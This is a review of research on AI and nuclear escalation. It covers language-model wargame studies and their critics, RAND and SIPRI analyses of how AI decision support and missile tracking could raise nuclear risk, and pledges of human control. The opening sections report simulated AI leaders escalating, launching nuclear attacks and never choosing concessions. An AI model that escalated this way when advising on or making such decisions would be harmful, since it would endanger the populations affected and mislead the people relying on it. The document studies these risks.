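In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model at a time control eight simulated nations. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Over 14 simulated days, each nation chose among 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. They ran ten simulations for each model in each of three scenarios, one of which began without any conflict.

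All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and built up their armed forces. In the scenario without an initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. In that scenario, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of the actions GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat chose and about 7% of those GPT-4-Base chose. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

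Chernavskikh and Palayer cite this experiment as a comparison of models with human players, but it had no human players. Rivera and colleagues only cited other studies of how people behave in similar games.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared national security experts with language models in a wargame. The 214 experts, divided into 48 teams, advised the US president in a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated similar teams. In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese crew members, and the teams had to plan a response.

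GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets. The models' simulated discussions contained little disagreement, and it made no significant difference whether the instructions described the team members as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

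The human results are worrying too. Lamparth and colleagues told some teams that the weapon was accurate and others that it was not, and also varied how well trained its crew was. Neither had a measurable effect on the experts' choices.

### The 2026 simulations

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models lead two nuclear powers against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

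At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning nuclear attacks on the battlefield, in 95% of the games, and the level of threatening a strategic strike in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios.

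Three moves ended in all-out nuclear war, but a model deliberately chose only one of them. The other two came from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one of those cases and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and enough territory won the game. Real leaders would also consider the damage to their cities, but in the game, mutual destruction ended play only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn.

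*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and found much less nuclear use. Researchers from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI gave eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. In crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

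Part of the contrast arises because small chances add up over many turns. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If each of two players had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on every turn, about 48% of such games would include nuclear use. Payne's count also includes every action above tactical use on his scale, one of which is a threat rather than actual use. The rest of the gap may come from the rules, the scenarios or the way a crisis worsens over many turns.

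The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The study had no human answers for comparison, but the inconsistency alone is a good reason not to rely on a single answer from such a model in a crisis.

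### What the critics say

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, reply that games between language models provide data about the models but little evidence of how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They see wargames as a way to study human judgement under pressure, and they value the discussion afterward, when players explain their decisions. They suspect that models escalate because the published literature on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than backing down.

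In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) propose that the instructions given to AI players can also cause escalation. The two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them set their own goals. The players avoided war, even after one side received additional tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The analysts ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that the evidence is weak, but it is enough to cast doubt on the idea that models escalate regardless of their instructions.

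The critics are right about human crises, and League and Dawson agree. But League and Dawson add that governments will probably use AI to inform security decisions, which makes the models' own behaviour worth studying. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, goes further and argues that AI simulations could test nuclear theory across many more scenarios than people can play. More runs measure a model's behaviour more precisely, but they don't remove its biases. In League and Dawson's games about the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened before.

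Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing models with people. In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from NSI, a security institute at George Mason University, NATO defence attachés played five turns against an AI-powered adversary. The attachés and outside specialists on Russia then assessed whether the AI had behaved as Russia plausibly would.

### From pathways to probabilities

To estimate the risk of a flash war, researchers would need to know how often rival automated forces meet in a crisis, how often an error then starts an exchange of fire, and how often that exchange grows into a war. Nobody knows these rates well enough to choose between the following two invented examples. Suppose such forces meet once every five years, 1% of meetings lead to an exchange and 10% of exchanges lead to war. The risk is 0.02% a year. If instead 10% of meetings lead to an exchange and half of those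 lead to war, the risk is 1% a year, or 50 times higher.

Wargames usually begin with a crisis, so they cannot show how often crises occur. Designers may also set the error rate, as Payne did when he gave nuclear-level actions a 5% to 15% chance of an accident. Players also tend to act more readily than real leaders do.

Games are more useful for finding a pathway to escalation and testing ways to block it. A navy could replay a crisis like the one in RAND's game with its weapons set to wait ten seconds after the first warning, and see whether the players still crossed each other's thresholds. It could also count the ships lost because of the delay and ask the players which of those losses they would have accepted.

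## How military AI could raise the risk of nuclear war

Researchers at RAND and SIPRI have also reasoned through how faster machines could lead to nuclear war, mostly by drawing on discussions among experts they convened. In May and June 2017, RAND held three workshops in California and Virginia, with 16, 19 and 15 participants, on how AI could affect nuclear security by 2040. The participants included nuclear specialists, AI researchers and American officials. The first group worked through fictional future scenarios, including one in which a collapsing North Korean regime attacks its neighbours. Later groups debated whether AI could find an enemy's hidden missiles and whether it should advise leaders in a crisis.

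Geist and Lohn (2018) report in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that workshop participants agreed that advanced AI could severely weaken strategic stability, but not on how or why. Those they call Complacents thought the necessary tasks would be too hard for AI even in 2040. Alarmists feared that AI would expose nuclear forces to attack, or seem to, and some would never trust an algorithm with any part of a nuclear decision. Subversionists expected enemies to trick the software, which might be reassuring if the deception kept missiles hidden but dangerous if it concealed an attack. The workshops probably attracted too few Complacents, since the engineers who came were unusually interested in AI safety.

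In *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) concluded that it was too early to know AI's overall effect on stability. They drew on SIPRI's regional workshops in Sweden, China and Sri Lanka, a further workshop in New York, and published material about the nuclear-armed states' AI programmes. AI could even help stability, for instance if a weaker state used it to offset a stronger rival's advantage. They found it hard to imagine AI alone triggering the use of nuclear weapons, and considered political tension, poor communication and unclear signals at least as important.

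Chernavskikh and Palayer's 2025 paper is based on existing literature. Its main conclusion is that AI could raise the risk of nuclear war even if nobody connected it to a nuclear weapon, by shaping the advice leaders receive or by improving conventional weapons that can destroy nuclear forces.

These conclusions are not fully independent. Chernavskikh and Palayer cite the 2020 report for several of their points, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York funded both publications. The experts' broad agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the reasons they give.

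### Where AI enters

Chernavskikh and Palayer identify three places where AI could affect the risk. Two are the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons and nuclear command and control, which is the sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order a launch. Among the delivery vehicles is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly steer itself after launch because radio signals travel poorly underwater. Geist and Lohn think Russia probably conceived it as a last means of retaliation in case American weapons destroyed or stopped its missiles, though Western observers took it for a doomsday weapon.

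AI in non-nuclear systems could also raise the risk of nuclear war because nuclear and conventional forces often share equipment, a problem known as entanglement. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect both nuclear and conventional attacks. If an enemy used AI to plan a cyberattack on these satellites, hoping to protect its conventional missiles from American defences, American commanders would lose part of their warning of a nuclear attack and couldn't tell whether that was the purpose. Even if the AI worked perfectly, they might respond as if their nuclear deterrent were under attack.

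This danger predates AI, but AI could increase it by making such an attack look more likely to succeed, both to the state planning it and to the state that fears it.

### When software advises leaders

The first pathway to nuclear war starts with a decision-support system. In a crisis, each side might use one to combine satellite images, intercepted messages and reports of troop movements. The system would update its assessment within seconds, so commanders would act sooner and their rivals would have less time to respond.

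The system then outputs an 85% chance that the other side is about to attack, and nobody can follow how it calculated that figure. An officer with an hour to spare could ask for the original images and a second opinion, but with four minutes left, automation bias makes it tempting to accept the number.

The estimate is also about what a rival intends, which no sensor can detect. A rival that moves its missile launchers out of their bases may be preparing to fire them or trying to protect them. If the leader assumes the worst and puts nuclear forces on alert, the rival's software may classify that alert as a sign of a coming attack. People still make every decision, but with less time and less understanding.

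The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is an example of extreme time pressure. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) recounts that India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and that one strike targeted an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. The adviser had reason to stress the danger, and the time limit had more to do with the missile's speed and the short distance than with its guidance. But the episode still gives Pakistan an incentive to automate more of its response.

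Chernavskikh and Palayer use a distinction between prediction and judgement made by the scholars Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay. AI is good at puzzles, such as calculating where a ballistic missile will land, but much worse at mysteries, such as whether a government will back down. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that AI therefore makes people more important in war, which suggests that a leader could benefit from the software's calculations and still make the judgement alone. This depends on leaders keeping prediction and judgement separate. If a system has tracked a hundred missiles correctly, leaders have some reason to trust it about missiles, but its estimate of an enemy's intentions may appear on the same screen and look just as precise.

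At RAND's workshops, some participants were sure that leaders would never let a computer influence a nuclear decision. Others, who tended to be younger, could easily imagine it. No nuclear exchange has ever occurred, so engineers have no real examples to train such software on, though Geist and Lohn point out that human advisers have none either. They also worry that an attacker might be more willing to strike first if it believed it could deceive the enemy's software with a pattern of launches that the software would classify as harmless.

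### Could better warning calm a crisis?

AI might also give leaders more time. In a made-up example, a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and analysts need ten to confirm the launch. Software that confirmed it in two minutes would give the leader eight more minutes to check the warning or call the other side.

Geist and Lohn see another benefit in more reliable warning systems, which would raise fewer false alarms. That matters most for states that plan to launch on warning. However, a government confident that it could predict its rival's reactions might take risks that it would avoid if it were unsure.

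The workshop participants expected the danger to be greatest just after a new capability entered use, when errors are common and users do not yet know its limits. Better warning is a good reason to develop the technology and to test it extensively in peacetime before anyone relies on it, but governments that fear falling behind may start relying on it sooner.

In 1983 Oko, the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system, malfunctioned and falsely indicated an incoming American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, chose not to report it to his superiors. Chernavskikh and Palayer cite the case as evidence of the value of human judgement, because AI cannot yet exercise doubt or weigh the moral consequences of a nuclear strike.

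The incident shows that an automated system can report a nuclear attack that is not happening, and that a person can stop the error from spreading. It does not show how reliably people do this. Even if half of all Soviet officers would have passed the alarm on, there was an even chance that the one on duty would not. The Patriot crews in Iraq also supervised an automated warning system, and they believed its false alarms. The incident also does not show that war would have followed if Petrov had passed the alarm on, since his superiors might have had doubts of their own.

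### When weapons can find nuclear forces

In the second pathway, autonomous search creates the familiar pressure to strike first, even without bad advice. Suppose state A deploys drones and satellites whose software looks for state B's mobile missile launchers, together with conventional missiles that can hit them. B cannot test A's software, so out of caution it assumes the system works well. When A's drones gather near the border in a crisis, B may fire first, prepare to launch on warning or let field commanders decide for themselves whether to launch. If A detects these preparations, it has a reason to attack while it still knows where the launchers are.

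Conventional weapons make the threat more believable, because A could use them without using nuclear weapons first. This might also make A bolder.

A mobile launcher is hard to destroy even after an attacker finds it, because it can drive away. Ten minutes after the last sighting, a launcher travelling at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 5 kilometres, an area of about 79 square kilometres. After two minutes, the area is only about 3 square kilometres. AI can help by updating the launcher's position more often and guiding the weapon in its last seconds, but the attacker still needs weapons nearby.

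According to a RAND model, an attacker whose missiles take ten minutes to arrive would need three 475-kiloton warheads to be confident of destroying one launcher. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles would be enough if launched from nearby, and conventional weapons might be enough if they arrived within a few minutes. RAND has not published the underlying research, so outsiders can't check the model's assumptions.

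The scholar Charles Glaser doubts that new technology will end the ability of advanced states to retaliate. Chernavskikh and Palayer cite him and qualify their own argument in the same way, since an attacker would have to destroy submarines, missile silos and airbases at nearly the same time, which AI does not make easy. They expect large, varied arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term, while smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. One group at RAND's second workshop, which included a prominent AI expert, also thought states could keep their launchers hidden by feeding misleading signals to the enemy's software.

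The objection is strong for Russia and the United States, but their leaders may not be persuaded by it. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory argued that AI and better sensors threaten even American missile submarines, and recommended adding missiles that travel by road. Chinese experts have similar worries about China's mobile launchers. Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system that almost works may be more dangerous than one that works, because neither side can be sure what would survive an attack. RAND has since returned to the contest between hiding and finding, but Burdette's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* describes the research as at an early stage.

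In 2024 and 2025, Ukrainian drones with AI guidance damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers, which form part of Russia's nuclear forces. Russia revised its doctrine to include drones among the air attacks that could justify nuclear use, but it did not use nuclear weapons. Attacks on nuclear forces therefore do not automatically lead to nuclear war. However, Russia still had thousands of warheads, and a state with a few dozen might have reacted differently.

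### How nuclear policies change the danger

A policy that reduces the risk from one pathway can increase the risk from the other. Chernavskikh and Palayer discuss alert levels and authorisation in connection with advice, and arsenal size in connection with attacks on nuclear forces. The other entries in the table follow from the same facts.

| Policy or condition | If software misleads a leader | If a rival can find nuclear forces |
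|---|---|---|
| High alert, as in Russia and the United States | Missiles can leave within minutes, so there is little time to discover the error | Missiles may escape destruction, but only if leaders act on a warning |
| No first use, with warheads usually stored apart, as in China and India | Preparing a launch takes longer, which leaves time to check | The state plans to absorb the first blow, so it worries more about what would survive |
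| Small arsenal, as in Pakistan and North Korea | Waiting to see whether an alarm is real feels riskier | The attacker has fewer targets to destroy |
| One leader can order a launch, as in France, Russia and the United States | Misleading one person may be enough | The order can go out before an attack lands |
| A group must agree, as may be the case in China | More people can question the advice | An attack on the leadership could prevent retaliation |

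The last problem led the Soviet Union to consider a system, known as Dead Hand, that would have automatically launched the country's surviving missiles if it lost contact with the political leadership. The Soviet Union reportedly chose a version called Perimetr, which would instead pass launch authority to commanders in the field, keeping a person in the loop.

Some states may also be moving away from safer arrangements. SIPRI reports that India has begun keeping some missiles in sealed canisters, which allow crews to attach warheads in advance. The United States says China may be moving towards launch on warning, and a retired Chinese missile officer has said that China can already retaliate before an enemy's warheads land.

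### AI among other new technologies

*Disrupting Deterrence* (Mazarr, Rhoades and colleagues, 2022), a study for the US Air Force, compares how eight technologies could affect the credibility and stability of deterrence over roughly the next 20 years. It also considers how China and Russia see each technology, and examines combinations of them.

They found that a single technology usually enables deterrence to fail but does not cause the failure. The greatest danger comes when several technologies together worsen an old problem, such as an aggressor's belief that it can win before the defender responds. They worry most about automation, hypersonic weapons, uncrewed systems and the manipulation of information. They consider interacting forms of automation especially dangerous for stability, which is similar to the concern about flash wars.

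This fits Boulanin and colleagues' conclusion that AI alone is unlikely to trigger nuclear use. But Mazarr and colleagues offer structured judgement rather than measurement. They say formal models would help little with so many ill-defined variables, and they do not estimate how likely any outcome is. Geist worked on both RAND reports, so it is not surprising that the reports agree.

### Promises of human control

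Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear decisions. France, Britain and the United States did so in a joint paper in 2022. China did so in a statement by Xi Jinping and Joe Biden in November 2024, and Pakistan endorsed a similar commitment at an international summit on military AI that year. According to SIPRI, Russia, India, Israel and North Korea have taken no clear official position. The head of Russia's missile forces has said that replacing a person in the decision to use nuclear weapons is "currently impractical", which does not rule it out in the future.

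Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) says the Xi–Biden statement was valuable partly because it showed that rivals could agree on the subject. Yet none of these promises defines human control. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decision. It is unclear whether that covers a program that chooses which satellite images the president's advisers see.

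SIPRI gives several reasons why the term remains vague. Governments keep their command systems secret and organise them differently. They also want to keep the option of responding at machine speed. Diplomats have borrowed much of their language from the talks on autonomous weapons, where Russia rejects discussion of "forms and degrees of human involvement". Some states without nuclear weapons objected to a promise of human control because it might imply that a nuclear attack is acceptable if a person orders it. The United States dropped the promise from a 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought wider support.

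Even a precise promise that humans will make the final decision to launch nuclear weapons would leave most of the danger in place. Bad advice from AI could mislead leaders before they decide, and the promise would not cover conventional drones that hunt missile launchers. Such promises still have some value because they rule out fully automatic launch and give governments a reason to keep talking. To reduce the risk from bad advice, Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest requiring several people to approve a launch and training operators to compare information from separate systems.

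### Rules that rivals can check

In *AI and International Security* (2023), UNIDIR's Ioana Puscas treated understanding the risks as groundwork for confidence-building measures, such as exchanges of information. Chernavskikh and Palayer draw on her work to describe three kinds of attack on military AI: corrupting a system so that it makes mistakes, stealing information from it and putting it out of action. These distinctions could help governments agree on which incidents to report to each other. A system that fails in a crisis may look sabotaged, even if the cause is a software fault.

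SIPRI also proposes rules about behaviour, modelled on a 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set procedures for encounters between their ships and aircraft. Another proposal is to ban autonomous nuclear weapons, including autonomous vehicles that could carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Russia would probably resist such a ban because it would affect Poseidon.

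Geist and Lohn suggest keeping weapons that could destroy mobile launchers a certain distance away from them. This addresses the second pathway directly, since flight time largely determines whether an attack would work. A distance limit is also easier to verify than a limit on software, because satellites can detect bases and missile batteries but cannot inspect code. Participants in RAND's workshops likewise thought that states might be able to monitor sensor platforms even if they could not control AI itself.

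China and the United States have made some progress on communication. On 24 September 2026, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Washington and agreed on a hotline for AI incidents. They set a November deadline for technical talks, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

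SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026), by Lora Saalman and Fei Su, compares the 2026 summit with earlier meetings between Xi and Biden, which took place on the sidelines of regional summits. Foreign ministry officials dominated those meetings, while trade officials and company executives had a larger role in 2026. Saalman and Su think this made it possible to discuss more concrete arrangements. The change may help with accidents involving commercial AI, but it is less obviously useful for reducing nuclear risks, because that requires the people who run the missile forces to take part.

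Other disputes could also stall the talks. The former US diplomat Jay Kimmel points out in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past efforts turned into airings of grievances or were derailed by unrelated issues. Even a working hotline would be too slow for the 30 to 45 seconds that Pakistan reportedly had in 2025, but it could still help two governments establish that a strike was an accident before they decide how to respond.
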